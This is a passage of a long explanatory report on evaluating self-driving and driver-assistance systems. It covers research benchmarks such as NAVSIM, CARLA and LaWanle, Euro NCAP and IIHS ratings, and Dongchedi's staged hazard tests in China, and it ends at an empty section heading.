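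NAVSIM's designers also removed scenes that were too easy. A program that held its speed and direction scored 79 out of 100 on the full data but only 21 on the filtered test set. A planner like Ego-MLP, which doesn't use cameras, scored 66, while the camera-based models scored about 84. NAVSIM therefore separates the two kinds of planner much better than nuScenes does.

By January 2026 the model in *Driving on Registers* (2026) had reached 94.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. This does not make it almost as safe as a person, because the benchmark's designers dropped every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, including any in which the human appeared to crash, leave the road or have a near miss. The human drivers therefore lose points almost only for progress, where they average 87.5 out of 100. A model can offset a few crashes by driving faster. DriveSuprim, for instance,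 averages 98.6 on collisions and 91.3 on progress, for an overall score of 93.5.

A second version of NAVSIM adds rules on traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. It also scores new plans made from computer-generated views near where the first plan would have ended. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that a planner loses no points for breaking a rule that the human also broke in the same scene. This is sensible if both cross a lane line to get around a parked truck, but it also excuses a planner that crosses the line for no reason.

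### Do good plans lead to good driving?

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores for eight models tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive to check whether NAVSIM predicts closed-loop results. The models' rankings on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.90. The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score on NAVSIM and ranked third overall there, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving. The older path-error measure had no significant correlation with closed-loop results in a separate group of seven models.

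Eight models are a small sample, and the Bench2Drive scores are subject to the steering problem. A ranking can also be roughly right even if none of the models drives well. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined only turns at junctions. Four models planned 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's turns successfully, but when they had to drive through turns in closed-loop simulators, they passed 9% to 68%, even though the marking was more lenient.

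The difference comes from accumulated errors. On NAVSIM, every plan starts from a position that a human driver reached or from a generated view close to it, so the model's own mistakes never take the car far off course. In the closed-loop tests, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by just 4 degrees as it entered a junction. The car then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns it had otherwise passed, depending on the model.

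### Moving planners from one benchmark to another

Researchers who develop software on one leaderboard may end up solving problems particular to that leaderboard. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) found that CARLA's obstacles varied so little that a planner could do well without properly understanding the scene. It also found that models overfit to the fixed paths of the automated driver they learned from.

*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) compares eight planners from three research communities under CARLA's version 2.1 rules. Six came from CARLA and one from nuPlan. The other, MTR, came from a Waymo contest in predicting how traffic will move, so the researchers had to add a controller that could drive. They tested each planner on four sets of full routes and then on individual traffic situations.

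| Planner | Origin | Input | Full routes | Single situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | CARLA | Exact positions | 75.1 | 53.0 |
| CaRL | CARLA | Exact positions | 74.4 | 42.8 |
| PDM-Lite | CARLA | Exact positions | 72.0 | 53.1 |
| TF++ | CARLA | Camera and laser | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| Diffusion-Planner | nuPlan | Exact positions | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| InterFuser | CARLA | Cameras and laser | 25.4 | 25.5 |
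| TCP | CARLA | Camera | 21.9 | 14.7 |
| MTR with added controller | Waymo | Exact positions | 20.4 | 30.4 |

The two outside planners, Diffusion-Planner and MTR, did poorly, but that doesn't prove they were worse planners. The researchers did not change Diffusion-Planner's network but translated CARLA's data into nuPlan's format, so its score also depends on the translation. MTR completed 90% of the full-route distance but broke many traffic rules, some of which its new controller did not account for.

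Atasever and colleagues conclude that exact positions help most on long routes, because perception errors have more time to accumulate. That conclusion depends heavily on TF++'s score of 2.5 on a set of long routes called Longest6, where it completed less than 5% of the distance. TF++ scored 90 on the shortest routes, higher than every other planner. It had also led on Longest6 in earlier work, so a technical problem in adapting it to the newer simulator could plausibly explain the low score. Without Longest6, its average would be 71, compared with 75 to 77 for the three leaders.

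*LaWanle* tests models more broadly, on 269 turns from three simulators that rebuild real streets from recordings. The table gives the percentage of turns each model passed. An asterisk means that the model's developers had trained the model or reported its results on that simulator.

| Model | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 13 | 38 | 54* |
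| WA-JEPA | 9 | 33 | 68* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66* | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 54* | 41 | 51 |
| Adapted openpilot | 76* | 56 | 47 |
| Recorded human drive | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The five models with a home simulator passed an average of 64% of turns on that simulator and 36% on others. The home advantage was far larger on AlpaSim, where the home models averaged 65% and the other models 11%, than on HUGSIM, where the averages were 61% and 48%. UniAD came second on HUGSIM and last on AlpaSim. Some of the ranking is uncertain, since UniAD's true pass rate on HUGSIM could be between 42% and 72%, but chance cannot explain the gap between its two results.

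The adapted openpilot model came first on two of the three simulators. The researchers built it themselves and trained it on AlpaSim. They consider Odyssey neutral, but Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Lao Siji*, their paper on the model, that its training recordings overlap with 68 of the 100 Odyssey routes.

### Errors in published scores

Many rankings are unreliable because researchers run the tests differently. *Common Mistakes* describes papers that compare scores from different CARLA benchmarks, train on towns reserved for testing, change the amount of traffic or leave out the dangerous situations. Some papers call an easier test by the name of a harder one. Others claim the best result in the field after comparing their models only with old ones. The guide doesn't name any of these papers, so readers can't check how common each mistake is.

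Chance also affects a model's score, which varies with the random numbers used in training and, in CARLA, can vary between runs of the same model. The guide recommends at least three runs and sometimes three separately trained copies. Even on NAVSIM, which gives identical scores when a test is repeated, three separately trained copies of the TransFuser model scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. UniAD's single score was 83.4, so researchers can't tell from these scores which model is better.

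Researchers can also tune a model to the test without meaning to. *S2Planner* (2026) notes that the first version of NAVSIM has no standard validation set, the separate data that developers use to choose between versions of a model. A team that instead chooses the version with the best test score will report a score that is partly due to luck.

An independent server prevents teams from inventing scores, but it doesn't show how they achieved them. The top three methods on CARLA's first leaderboard had published their code and models, yet other researchers who ran them got significantly weaker results. NAVSIM's leaderboard now requires teams to release their code and models.

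Researchers also disagree about whether simulators are realistic enough. *Common Mistakes* argues that they probably are. It cites TransFuser, whose designers developed it entirely on CARLA's artificial images. After the organisers of NAVSIM's 2024 contest retrained it on real images, it beat most of the 463 entries. The guide calls this evidence anecdotal, and the group that publishes the guide also publishes NAVSIM. Gao and colleagues left CARLA out of *LaWanle* because they think its game-like images and few scripted scenes encourage overfitting.

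### People as the standard

A benchmark can score planners against paths that people rate as good, instead of against a single recorded driver. For its end-to-end driving dataset, released in 2025, Waymo collected recordings of rare and difficult situations and had people score several possible paths through each. A planner earns a high score if its path is close to one the raters liked, even if the recorded driver did something else. This fixes one of the main faults of nuScenes. But the test is still open-loop, so a planner that makes a good first decision and then drifts off course could score well. Waymo also chose the scenes, which would matter if it entered its own taxi software.

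In *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026) propose a "driver foundation model", a large model of human driving that would serve as a reference for automated cars. They would train it on drone videos, which show every vehicle at a junction without the blind spots of a car's sensors. By January 2026 they had extracted more than 7.5 million road users' paths.

An evaluator would enter a situation into the model, including the weather and type of vehicle, and get back a typical human path and the range of human behaviour. For example, the evaluator would investigate if a robotaxi braked harder than 95% of drivers do when merging in the rain. The model would also cover comfort, travel time and energy use. Zhang and colleagues say that the simpler driver models now in use handle only one to three road users at a time.

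So far this is a position paper, with no trained model or test results. Its hardest problem is that common driving habits are not always good ones. If most drivers in a city follow too closely, a car that keeps a safe distance will look abnormal. The evaluator would still have to decide which human habits an automated car should copy. Dangerous situations are also rare in ordinary traffic, so the model would have the least data on the situations where a reference matters most. The paper suggests generating artificial examples, but part of the human standard would then be based on generated data instead of human driving.

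### Why commercial systems are missing

None of these tables includes the software that drives a Waymo, Tesla or Zoox vehicle, partly because each company designs its software for its own sensors. NAVSIM's recordings come from eight cameras and five laser scanners in fixed positions on a different car. CARLA lets teams place their own sensors but allows at most eight cameras, two laser scanners and two radars, and a game engine generates its images. A company would probably have to retrain its software to take part, and the score would then apply to a version that has never carried passengers.

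Companies also keep their software closed, but CARLA requires teams to upload their code to an outside server, and NAVSIM's leaderboard requires them to publish it. *Common Mistakes* suggests releasing code under a licence that forbids commercial use, though competitors could still study it. The guide adds that many papers from company laboratories use neither public data nor public benchmarks, so other researchers can't tell whether the ideas work.

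A company would also gain little from a high score, because city officials and riders don't follow these leaderboards. A robotaxi operator that finished behind a university team would have to explain why, which adds to the usual reasons for withholding results.

Openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that people use on real roads. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues ran its driving model on four benchmarks without retraining it, though they added their own software to control its speed. On AlpaSim it scored 0.38 out of 1, higher than all four research models that had not been trained on it, even though openpilot's makers did not design it to turn at junctions. On HUGSIM it came last overall but had the best collision score, because it often stopped and completed only 22% of the average route.

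The researchers then retrained 5% of the model's parameters, mostly on AlpaSim drives, and its AlpaSim score rose from 0.38 to 0.91. This suggests that a commercial system entered without adaptation could score badly mainly because the benchmark was unfamiliar. The adapted model finished third in the 2026 AlpaSim challenge run by NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers. NVIDIA has also released Alpamayo 1.5, the model that passed 66% of turns on the company's own simulator and 28% on Odyssey. Outsiders can download and modify both models, but neither is the complete software of a driverless taxi.

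## Safety ratings for car buyers

Unlike university leaderboards, consumer-safety organisations test cars that people can buy and publish the results by make and model. Their crash-test stars are an obvious template for a public rating of self-driving cars. But the only driving automation they have graded so far is driver assistance, and a large part of each grade depends on how well the system keeps the driver attentive.

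### How a car earns its stars

NHTSA began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s through its New Car Assessment Program, or NCAP. Other regions copied the idea and the name. Michiel van Ratingen, secretary general of the European program, Euro NCAP, reports in *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2025) that it has issued more than 1,000 ratings since 1997.

Euro NCAP concentrates on popular models. In the third quarter of 2025, models with a current rating made up 78% of new cars registered in the EU and the UK. Euro NCAP publishes its test procedures, so manufacturers know how a laboratory will test their cars. The laboratory converts the results into points, which Euro NCAP weights and converts into a star rating. The 2026 rules, which Euro NCAP (2025) calls the largest revision since 2009, group the tests into four stages.

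| Stage | Weight | Examples of what Euro NCAP tests |
|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 20% | Seat-belt reminders, driver monitoring, speed assistance |
| Crash avoidance | 20% | Automatic braking, lane keeping |
| Crash protection | 50% | Injuries to occupants, pedestrians and cyclists |
| Post-crash safety | 10% | Emergency calls, information for rescuers |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and steering assistance together account for 20 of the 100 points for safe driving, or 4% of the whole rating. A car can therefore earn five stars with mediocre driver assistance.

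Star ratings have no legal force, but a low one can reduce a manufacturer's sales. Company fleets add to the pressure on manufacturers because one purchasing policy can cover thousands of cars. In its 2022 strategy, *Vision 2030*, Euro NCAP says it wants fleet operators to include advanced speed assistance in those policies.

Manufacturers seem to respond to safety ratings. In the United States, IIHS introduced a harder test of automatic braking, and more than 70% of the 85 models from 2025 that it tested did well, even though its awards did not yet require the test. So far, more than 77% of the 2026 models tested have done well, though some of the rise may reflect which models IIHS tested first.

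The American government's ratings are changing more slowly. In May 2026 NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* (2026) proposed adding automatic braking for pedestrians behind a reversing car to the technologies it recommends. NHTSA would tell buyers which models have a system that passes its test. According to Liu and colleagues, China's official program, C-NCAP, works much like the American and European ones. All three check whether a particular safety feature works in a situation the testers have set up. Liu and colleagues consider this too narrow for a car that makes every driving decision itself.

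Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, relies partly on other organizations' crash tests. It rates a car's safety as Basic, Better or Best and includes IIHS results in that rating, so a buyer who finds that the two organizations agree about a car's safety does not have two fully independent assessments. After IIHS updated its ratings in 2026, the BMW X1 and Subaru Crosstrek Hybrid rose to Best and the Audi A3 fell, according to Consumer Reports' *Safest New Cars of 2026, According to the IIHS*. Consumer Reports' overall score also covers its own evaluations of braking, handling and how easy the controls are to use, Quartz reports.

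### Euro NCAP's grades for assisted driving

Since 2020 Euro NCAP has also graded systems that combine adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in its lane. It publishes these grades separately from its star ratings because they are only indirectly related to casualties and many of the systems are optional extras. Under the current *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a system can earn up to 200 points and needs 160 for Very Good, 140 for Good, 120 for Moderate and 100 for Entry.

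Half of the points are for "assistance competence", which depends on two scores out of 100. One of these, the vehicle assistance score, measures how well the system drives, with 45 points for cruise control, 30 for steering and 25 for keeping to speed limits. The laboratory uses a track to check how the car responds to stationary, slow and braking vehicles ahead, including motorcycles, and to pedestrians and cyclists travelling in the same direction.

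The driver engagement score measures how well the system keeps the driver involved. It has four equal parts:

- Consumer information covers the system's name, advertising and instructions. A name containing "assist" earns 10 points, a neutral name earns 5, and one containing "auto" or "pilot" earns none.
- System status covers whether the display makes clear how much help the car is giving, and whether the car alerts the driver when that help decreases.
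- Driver monitoring covers whether the car notices long glances away from the road, repeated short ones and phone use. The manufacturer submits a file predicting the system's score, and the laboratory makes spot checks.
- Driving collaboration covers whether the driver can steer while the system is on. At 72 km/h, the laboratory swerves within the lane as if to avoid a pothole, and measures how hard the system resists.

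Euro NCAP then takes the lower of the two scores as the assistance competence score, on the principle that a more capable system must do more to keep its driver engaged. A system that drives better can therefore get a worse grade, as with these two invented cars.

| | Capable system | Modest system |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle assistance | 90 | 72 |
| Driver engagement | 50 | 75 |
| Assistance competence (the lower of the two) | 50 | 72 |
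| Safety backup | 75 | 75 |
| Total out of 200 | 125 | 147 |
| Grade | Moderate | Good |

Raising the capable system's driver engagement score from 50 to 65 would lift its grade to Good, but improving its driving score from 90 to 100 would not change the grade. A system that drove perfectly but scored zero for engagement could get no higher than Entry.

Safety backup, worth the other 100 points, covers what happens when something goes wrong. Testers block each sensor in turn, such as a camera or radar, to see whether the system refuses to operate. They also let go of the wheel at 80 km/h, and the car earns points if it keeps steering and brings itself to a controlled stop or slows to a crawl. It earns more if it first moves to a slower lane or the hard shoulder. *“Wide differences” in safety of driver assistance systems says Euro NCAP*, by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety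 group, describes a system that stopped steering but kept its speed after a long period without input from the driver.

Half of the backup points are for avoiding collisions using the emergency systems and driver assistance together. In one test, a car travelling at 70 km/h pulls in front of the tested car, which is travelling at 120 km/h, half a second before they would collide. The tested car gets one point for avoiding the collision, half a point for cutting its impact speed by more than 30 km/h, and a quarter of a point for an early enough warning if it still crashes.

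In June 2025 the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X received Very Good, according to Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025). The Tesla Model S and Volvo EX30 received Moderate. Carscoops reports that the Model S scored only 30% for assistance competence, compared with 74% for the Kia. If the thresholds were the same then as now, the Tesla must have scored at least 90% for safety backup to reach Moderate. The grade alone doesn't show such an uneven result, though Euro NCAP's guide for buyers, *Assisted Driving gradings*, says that Moderate can include unbalanced systems with a good safety backup.

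The 2026 rules also link a car's star rating to its assisted driving system. A car with such a system must earn at least half of the points for driver monitoring and at least half of those for driving collaboration. Otherwise, its star rating includes no points for driver monitoring, which are worth up to 5% of the total. The penalty applies even if the system is an optional extra, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by leaving the system off the basic model.

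### IIHS ratings of safeguards

IIHS grades driver assistance systems on their safeguards against misuse and inattention, not on how well they drive. The grades are good, acceptable, marginal and poor. IIHS announced the program in January 2022 and expected to publish the first ratings that year (IIHS, 2022), but did not publish them until March 2024.

To test driver monitoring, the engineers cover the camera, hide the driver's face, or have the driver look down or let go of the wheel. If a system allows hands-free driving, they also have the driver hold a phone-sized foam block. A system should not start under any of these conditions, and it should alert the driver if it is already running.

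The engineers also time how the system responds when a driver stops paying attention. The system should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds. It should add a third kind or begin slowing the car within 20 seconds, and begin slowing within 35 seconds at the latest. It should then call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive. In one trial, Lexus Teammate gave its first alerts after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven of the 14 systems failed to give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

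IIHS rated one of those 14 systems acceptable overall, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). In the table, G means good, A acceptable, M marginal and P poor.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Reminders | Emergency response | Lane changes | Restarting after a stop | Shared steering | Safety features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
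| Lexus Teammate | A | M | G | A | G | A | G | G |
| GM Super Cruise | M | P | G | G | P | A | P | G |
| Nissan ProPILOT with Navi-link | M | M | A | M | G | G | G | A |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | P | M | P | A | G | P | G | A |
| Ford BlueCruise | P | A | G | M | G | M | G | P |
| Ford cruise control with lane centring | P | A | G | M | G | G | G | P |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | P | P | P | P | G | M | G | P |
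| Genesis cruise control with lane following | P | P | P | P | G | G | G | P |
| Lexus cruise control with lane tracing | P | P | P | P | G | G | G | M |
| Mercedes-Benz Distronic with steering | P | M | P | A | G | G | G | P |
| Nissan ProPILOT 2.0 | P | P | A | M | G | G | G | G |
| Tesla Autopilot | P | P | P | A | G | P | P | P |
| Tesla FSD | P | P | A | A | P | P | P | P |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | P | P | P | M | G | G | G | P |

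IIHS gives some categories more weight than others, which affects the ranking. GM Super Cruise has a higher overall rating than Ford BlueCruise, although an equally weighted score, with 3 points for each good, 2 for each acceptable and 1 for each marginal, would give Super Cruise 11 points and BlueCruise 13. One large difference between them is in safety features, where BlueCruise received a poor rating. This category covers whether the automation works with seat belts undone or automatic braking switched off.

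The ratings also penalise some capabilities of more automated cars. Super Cruise and FSD were the only systems that would change lanes without driver input, and both were rated poor for lane changes. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* requires the driver to initiate or confirm every lane change.

In January 2026 IIHS still listed the same 14 systems, all on cars from model years 2021 to 2024. IIHS had expected rapid improvement, because each category had at least one system that did well and some fixes needed only a software update. Without new ratings, buyers can't tell whether the systems have improved. The incentive to improve is also weaker than in Europe, because a car can win a 2026 Top Safety Pick, one of IIHS's two awards, without a safeguard rating. The award's requirements, listed in full in IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), cover only crash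 tests, headlights and braking for pedestrians.

### A good grade for a worse driver

It makes sense for both organisations to focus on the driver, who has less reason to keep watching for mistakes when a system makes few of them. IIHS regards these systems as a convenience and says there is no evidence that they make driving safer. Euro NCAP wants to use its grades to teach buyers that the systems aren't automated, and to discourage designs that create new risks.

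A buyer who sees "Very Good" for assisted driving may reasonably misread it to mean that the car drives very well. Even journalists disagree about what the scores mean. Carmudi's *Euro NCAP begins testing driver-assist technologies* explains assistance competence as how well the systems work, while Carscoops explains it as how well the system communicates with the driver, so each describes roughly half of it.

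IIHS avoids some of this confusion by putting "safeguards" in the name of its rating. Euro NCAP could print the vehicle assistance and driver engagement scores next to the grade, so that buyers could see which one had limited it. Even then, the vehicle assistance score would be a poor guide to city driving. A system can earn only 3 points in total for responding to curves, roundabouts, junctions, traffic lights and stop signs, less than a third of what it gets for having "assist" in its name.

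The two organisations also disagree about when a car should set off again by itself after a stop. Euro NCAP gives a car 3 points if its cruise control does this, and 1.5 if the driver has to restart it. IIHS marks a car down if it sets off by itself after a stop of more than two minutes, or while the driver is looking away. A manufacturer can satisfy both by using a camera to check the driver's eyes and a timer to prevent automatic restarts after two minutes, but a simpler system may have to do worse in one rating to do better in the other.

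These grades can't simply carry over to driverless cars. Driver engagement would mean nothing in a car without a driver, so an evaluator would have to replace it with a much broader test of the car's driving. Some of the safety backup tests would still be useful, especially covering the sensors to see whether the car stops safely.

### Obstacles to a star rating for driverless cars

Crash tests mostly measure steel, seat belts and airbags, which are much the same in every car of a given model and don't change after purchase. Driving software can vary between those cars and change later, and robotaxis aren't for sale.

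A laboratory can get an ordinary car from a dealer without the manufacturer's consent. To test a robotaxi on a track, it needs the operator's cooperation, and an operator that expects a bad grade can refuse. Black-box tests would make cooperation easier, because the developer would only have to lend a car. The laboratory could limit the developer's influence during such a test by following Euro NCAP's rules for laboratories. Under those rules, manufacturers may request changes to the laboratory's setup of a car but may not make them themselves, and the laboratory can expel their staff for repeated interference.

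Operators could still refuse to lend a car for testing. A city or state could require them to lend one as a condition of their operating permit. This requirement would also replace the pressure from car buyers that ratings normally depend on.

Software updates can make even the current grades out of date. IIHS tested Tesla's systems with software from before a recall in December 2023, and says it may adjust its ratings after such changes. It names the software version next to Tesla's grade, which at least lets buyers see when a result is out of date. Euro NCAP treats ratings as expired after six years, which is far too long for software that may change every few weeks. In *Vision 2030* it promised a policy for updates that affect a car's overall performance. A driverless car's grade would have to lapse after every major update until the laboratory retested the car.

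Testing a single car can also misrepresent a fleet. Cars of the same model may have different equipment, so Euro NCAP publishes two ratings. In September 2026, it gave the Cupra Raval four stars with standard equipment and five with an optional safety pack (Euro NCAP, 2026). IIHS limits each safeguard rating to the model it tested, even when the manufacturer uses the same name for systems in other cars.

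Faults in individual cars are harder to find. If one robotaxi in 20 has a badly aligned sensor, a laboratory that tests one car will probably miss the problem. It would need to test 59 cars for a 95% chance of finding at least one with the fault. Full track tests on that many cars would be impractical, but testers could quickly check the sensors if the operator let them choose the cars at random.

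Self-driving cars also differ in their operating domains, so a single star rating would compare a car that drives itself only in motorway traffic jams with a taxi that handles a whole city. The most practical proposal is in *Vision 2030*, where Euro NCAP suggests comparing systems that offer a similar function, such as cars approved under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which covers Level 3 systems. Evaluators could rank these cars by testing them all in rare situations that the regulation's minimum tests leave out, though the group might contain very few cars.

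Some cars also check their maps and will not operate outside approved roads. For driver-assistance tests, Euro NCAP recommends that the manufacturer mark the test track as a highway in the car's map. This may be enough for a highway system, but not for a robotaxi that relies on a detailed map.

A rating also becomes less useful when most cars get the top grade. In November 2025, Euro NCAP gave five stars to 18 of the 23 cars in its largest group test of the year (Euro NCAP, 2025). The simplest remedy is for buyers to look at the percentage scores behind the stars, as Euro NCAP advised. The other is to make the tests harder. In 2021, IIHS introduced a side-impact test with 82% more crash energy because people were still dying in severe side crashes (IIHS, 2025). Euro NCAP now plans to revise its rules every three years.

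Harder tests give manufacturers a new target, but they also mean that a five-star rating from 2026 is not equivalent to one from 2025. For driverless cars, testers would have to find situations difficult enough to tell good systems apart and common enough to matter on the road, and vary them from one test to the next. Percentage scores would help only if each car faced enough tests to make small differences in score meaningful.

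### Plans for rating automated driving

No major ratings organisation has published a test procedure or a start date for grading driverless taxis. Euro NCAP has come closest to announcing a rating for automated driving in cars that people can buy, after years of delay. In its 2025 Roadmap, published in 2017, Euro NCAP planned to classify cars by the type and degree of automation, separately from their star ratings. In *Vision 2030*, published five years later, it said it was too early to tell whether the approach used for assisted driving would also work for automated systems. In its review of the star rating, Euro NCAP (2023) gave uncertainty about automated driving as one reason for planning only as far as 2028.

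Van Ratingen's 2025 talk lists "Automated Driving functions" under safe driving among the topics for Euro NCAP's 2029 revision, but gives no tests or scoring rules. If Euro NCAP rates these functions, their score could become part of the ordinary star rating, where safe driving as a whole now carries only a fifth of the weight.

Newer programs elsewhere still focus on driver assistance. In July 2026 the Southeast Asian ratings body launched a dedicated assessment of Level 2 systems, which *ASEAN NCAP launches IVASA* (Lee, 2026) describes as the first in the region. IIHS has studied Waymo's crash record, but IIHS rates automation only in cars with a driver at the wheel.

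## Tests and rankings by journalists, owners and analysts

Journalists, campaigners and car owners have run their own tests without waiting for the official programs. Most of these tests cover driver assistance, because anyone can buy or borrow a car that has it.

The American magazine Motor Trend made an early attempt in the 2010s, comparing one car each from Tesla, Hyundai, Cadillac and Mercedes-Benz. Digital Trends' *No surprises as first driver-assistance tests begin* describes the method. On a closed loop, the testers measured how each car braked, accelerated and kept its distance behind another car. They also covered the steering wheels with aluminium foil and taped wires to the driver's hands, so that every touch closed a circuit and showed how often the driver had to help. The Tesla did best, but Motor Trend named no winner because it thought the four systems were too unequal to compare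 fairly.

### Fifteen staged hazards in China

On July 23, 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi released a much larger test of driver assistance, covering 36 models from more than 20 brands. Dongchedi closed a real highway and some city streets, then staged 15 hazards with other cars, scooters and dummies. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* explains that a track can't fully test systems that follow a navigation route, because they will not switch on where there is no route.

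Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) lists the six highway hazards used. In one, the car ahead swerved at the last moment to reveal a stopped vehicle, while traffic on the left blocked any escape. The others were roadworks, roadworks at night with a truck jutting into the lane, an unlit car across two lanes at night, a driver cutting across from a slip road, and a boar running across the road. The nine city hazards included children running out from beside stopped scooters, a car reversing into the road, and a simple U-turn.

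ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) gives the number of runs.

| | Highway | City |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 36 | 26 |
| Hazards | 6 | 9 |
| Runs | 183 | 233 |
| Passes | 44 (24%) | 103 (44%) |
| Tesla Model X | 5 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 9 |

The cars passed 147 of 416 runs, or 35.3%. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025), the fullest account in English, gives Dongchedi's average as 35.74%, perhaps because the website averaged the pass rates for each hazard instead of pooling the runs. The "216 crashes" in some headlines is 36 cars multiplied by six hazards, not a count of crashes. Not every car ran every test, because some were too damaged to continue and Dongchedi entered only the best car of each brand in some of the harder situations.

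No model passed every test, and 15 failed every highway test. The best Chinese models on the highway, including the Xpeng G6 and Aito M9, passed three of six tests, according to Mezha. In the city, Toyota's bZ3X, which it builds with the Chinese carmaker GAC, passed seven of nine tests and tied for second behind the Model X. Eleven of the 26 cars hit the children.

### How much one run can show

Dongchedi says it gave each car one attempt at each hazard, which is too few to rank most of the field. Two cars that each had a two-in-three chance of passing any highway hazard would still finish at least two passes apart about 36% of the time. The gap between the Teslas and the best Chinese cars was two passes.

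Tesla's overall lead on the highway is harder to attribute to luck. Its two cars passed 10 of their 12 runs, while the other 34 cars passed 34 of 171, or 20%. Its lead in the city was smaller. When Electrek averaged the results of each brand's cars, it judged that Avatr and Aito had done about as well as Tesla there.

Cars from the same brand performed inconsistently. The two Teslas failed different highway tests. The Model X drove into the roadworks, and the Model 3 hit the boar. Aito's M7 got past the truck at night, but the M9, which had the brand's most advanced system, did not. Electrek suspected that chance affected some of the results.

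The Model 3's results support that suspicion. At the first city hazard, it avoided a collision by driving into the cycle lane, but on a second try it took the correct route and gave way. The second try also conflicts with Dongchedi's statement that each car had one attempt, though it isn't clear whether the retry counted.

Critics also said that Dongchedi had varied the speed and following distance between models, and that people had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors. Dongchedi replied that conditions were the same for every car and that the results applied only to the situations tested. It also complained that people were misusing the videos to spread false claims, according to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*.

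The unequal following distances were unfair if the testers set them, but if a system itself kept only ten metres behind a truck, the crash that followed fairly counts against it. The test driver often remarked that the cars were following too closely. Publishing logs of speed, distance and pedal use for every run would resolve most of the dispute.

Li Nan, a former executive at the phone maker Meizu, defends the test differently in ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025). Li argues that nobody can control every variable on a real road, so an "unfair" test may be closer to what owners experience. This is a good reason to vary the conditions, but each car then needs more runs, because uncontrolled differences average out only over many attempts.

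Other tests have ranked the brands differently. The British magazine Auto Express compared driver assistance in seven popular models in November 2026, and it placed Jaecoo and Leapmotor last and also marked Tesla down, according to Walla's *הסינים וטסלה בתחתית* (2026).

### What the companies and the police said

Elon Musk reposted the results and said that Tesla had come first without any local training data, which Chinese law restricts it from exporting. Grace Tao, a Tesla vice president in China, wrote "We don't care about rankings" and said the purpose of the test was to remind people to watch the road. Huawei's car alliance, which includes Aito and Luxeed, said it had seen the test and would not comment. A GAC Toyota manager advertised the bZ3X's score but added that even the best systems only assist the driver. A manager at Voyah, which had no car in the test, called for mandatory national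 standards.

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, first shared the film as a joint production with Dongchedi, then edited its post to remove its own name. On the day of the film's release, the head of the Ministry of Public Security's traffic bureau told reporters that no car on sale in China could drive itself. *Assisted driving not self-driving, police say* (Wang, 2025) reports that he promised closer oversight of carmakers and warned that drivers who misuse driver-assistance systems could face criminal charges.

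The Chinese government was already tightening its rules after a fatal crash in March 2025 involving a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance. A mandatory safety standard for such systems takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

### A tester that sells advertising

Dongchedi earns most of its money from advertising and has run a car-trading service since 2021, according to China Money Network's *ByteDance prepares subsidiary Dongchedi for IPO* (2024). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, spun it off in 2023. By February 2026 Dongchedi was considering a share sale of $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to people familiar with the plan cited in Bloomberg's *ByteDance-backed Dongchedi is said to consider Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Dongchedi therefore has business reasons to please carmakers and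 to attract viewers.

Carmakers had also disputed an earlier Dongchedi test, which measured the winter battery range of 19 hybrids in December 2023. BYD took the top four places, while Aito's M7 reached 32% of its claimed range. *Geely, Great Wall, and Aito Question Battery Life Tests* (Zhang, 2023) reports that Aito accused the testers of repeatedly opening the doors and windows in extreme cold with the heating on. Geely complained that the cars had not had equal time to prepare. Dongchedi answered that every car had started fully charged, at minus 20°C and under the same rules.

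A month later, Aito and Luxeed stopped advertising on the site (TechNode, *Huawei suspends advertising on major online car sales portals*, 2024). This looks like retaliation, although the brands also left two rival websites. Huawei said its contracts had run out (Li and Wei, *Expired Collabs Drove Aito, Luxeed to Exit Auto Websites, Huawei Says*, 2024).

The test made nearly every brand in it look bad, so it is unlikely to have been designed to favour advertisers. The stronger temptation is probably to make the tests dramatic, because a car that fails to stop for a child makes a more exciting film than one that stops. The series had more than 9 million views on one Chinese video site within a week.

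### Films made to prove a point

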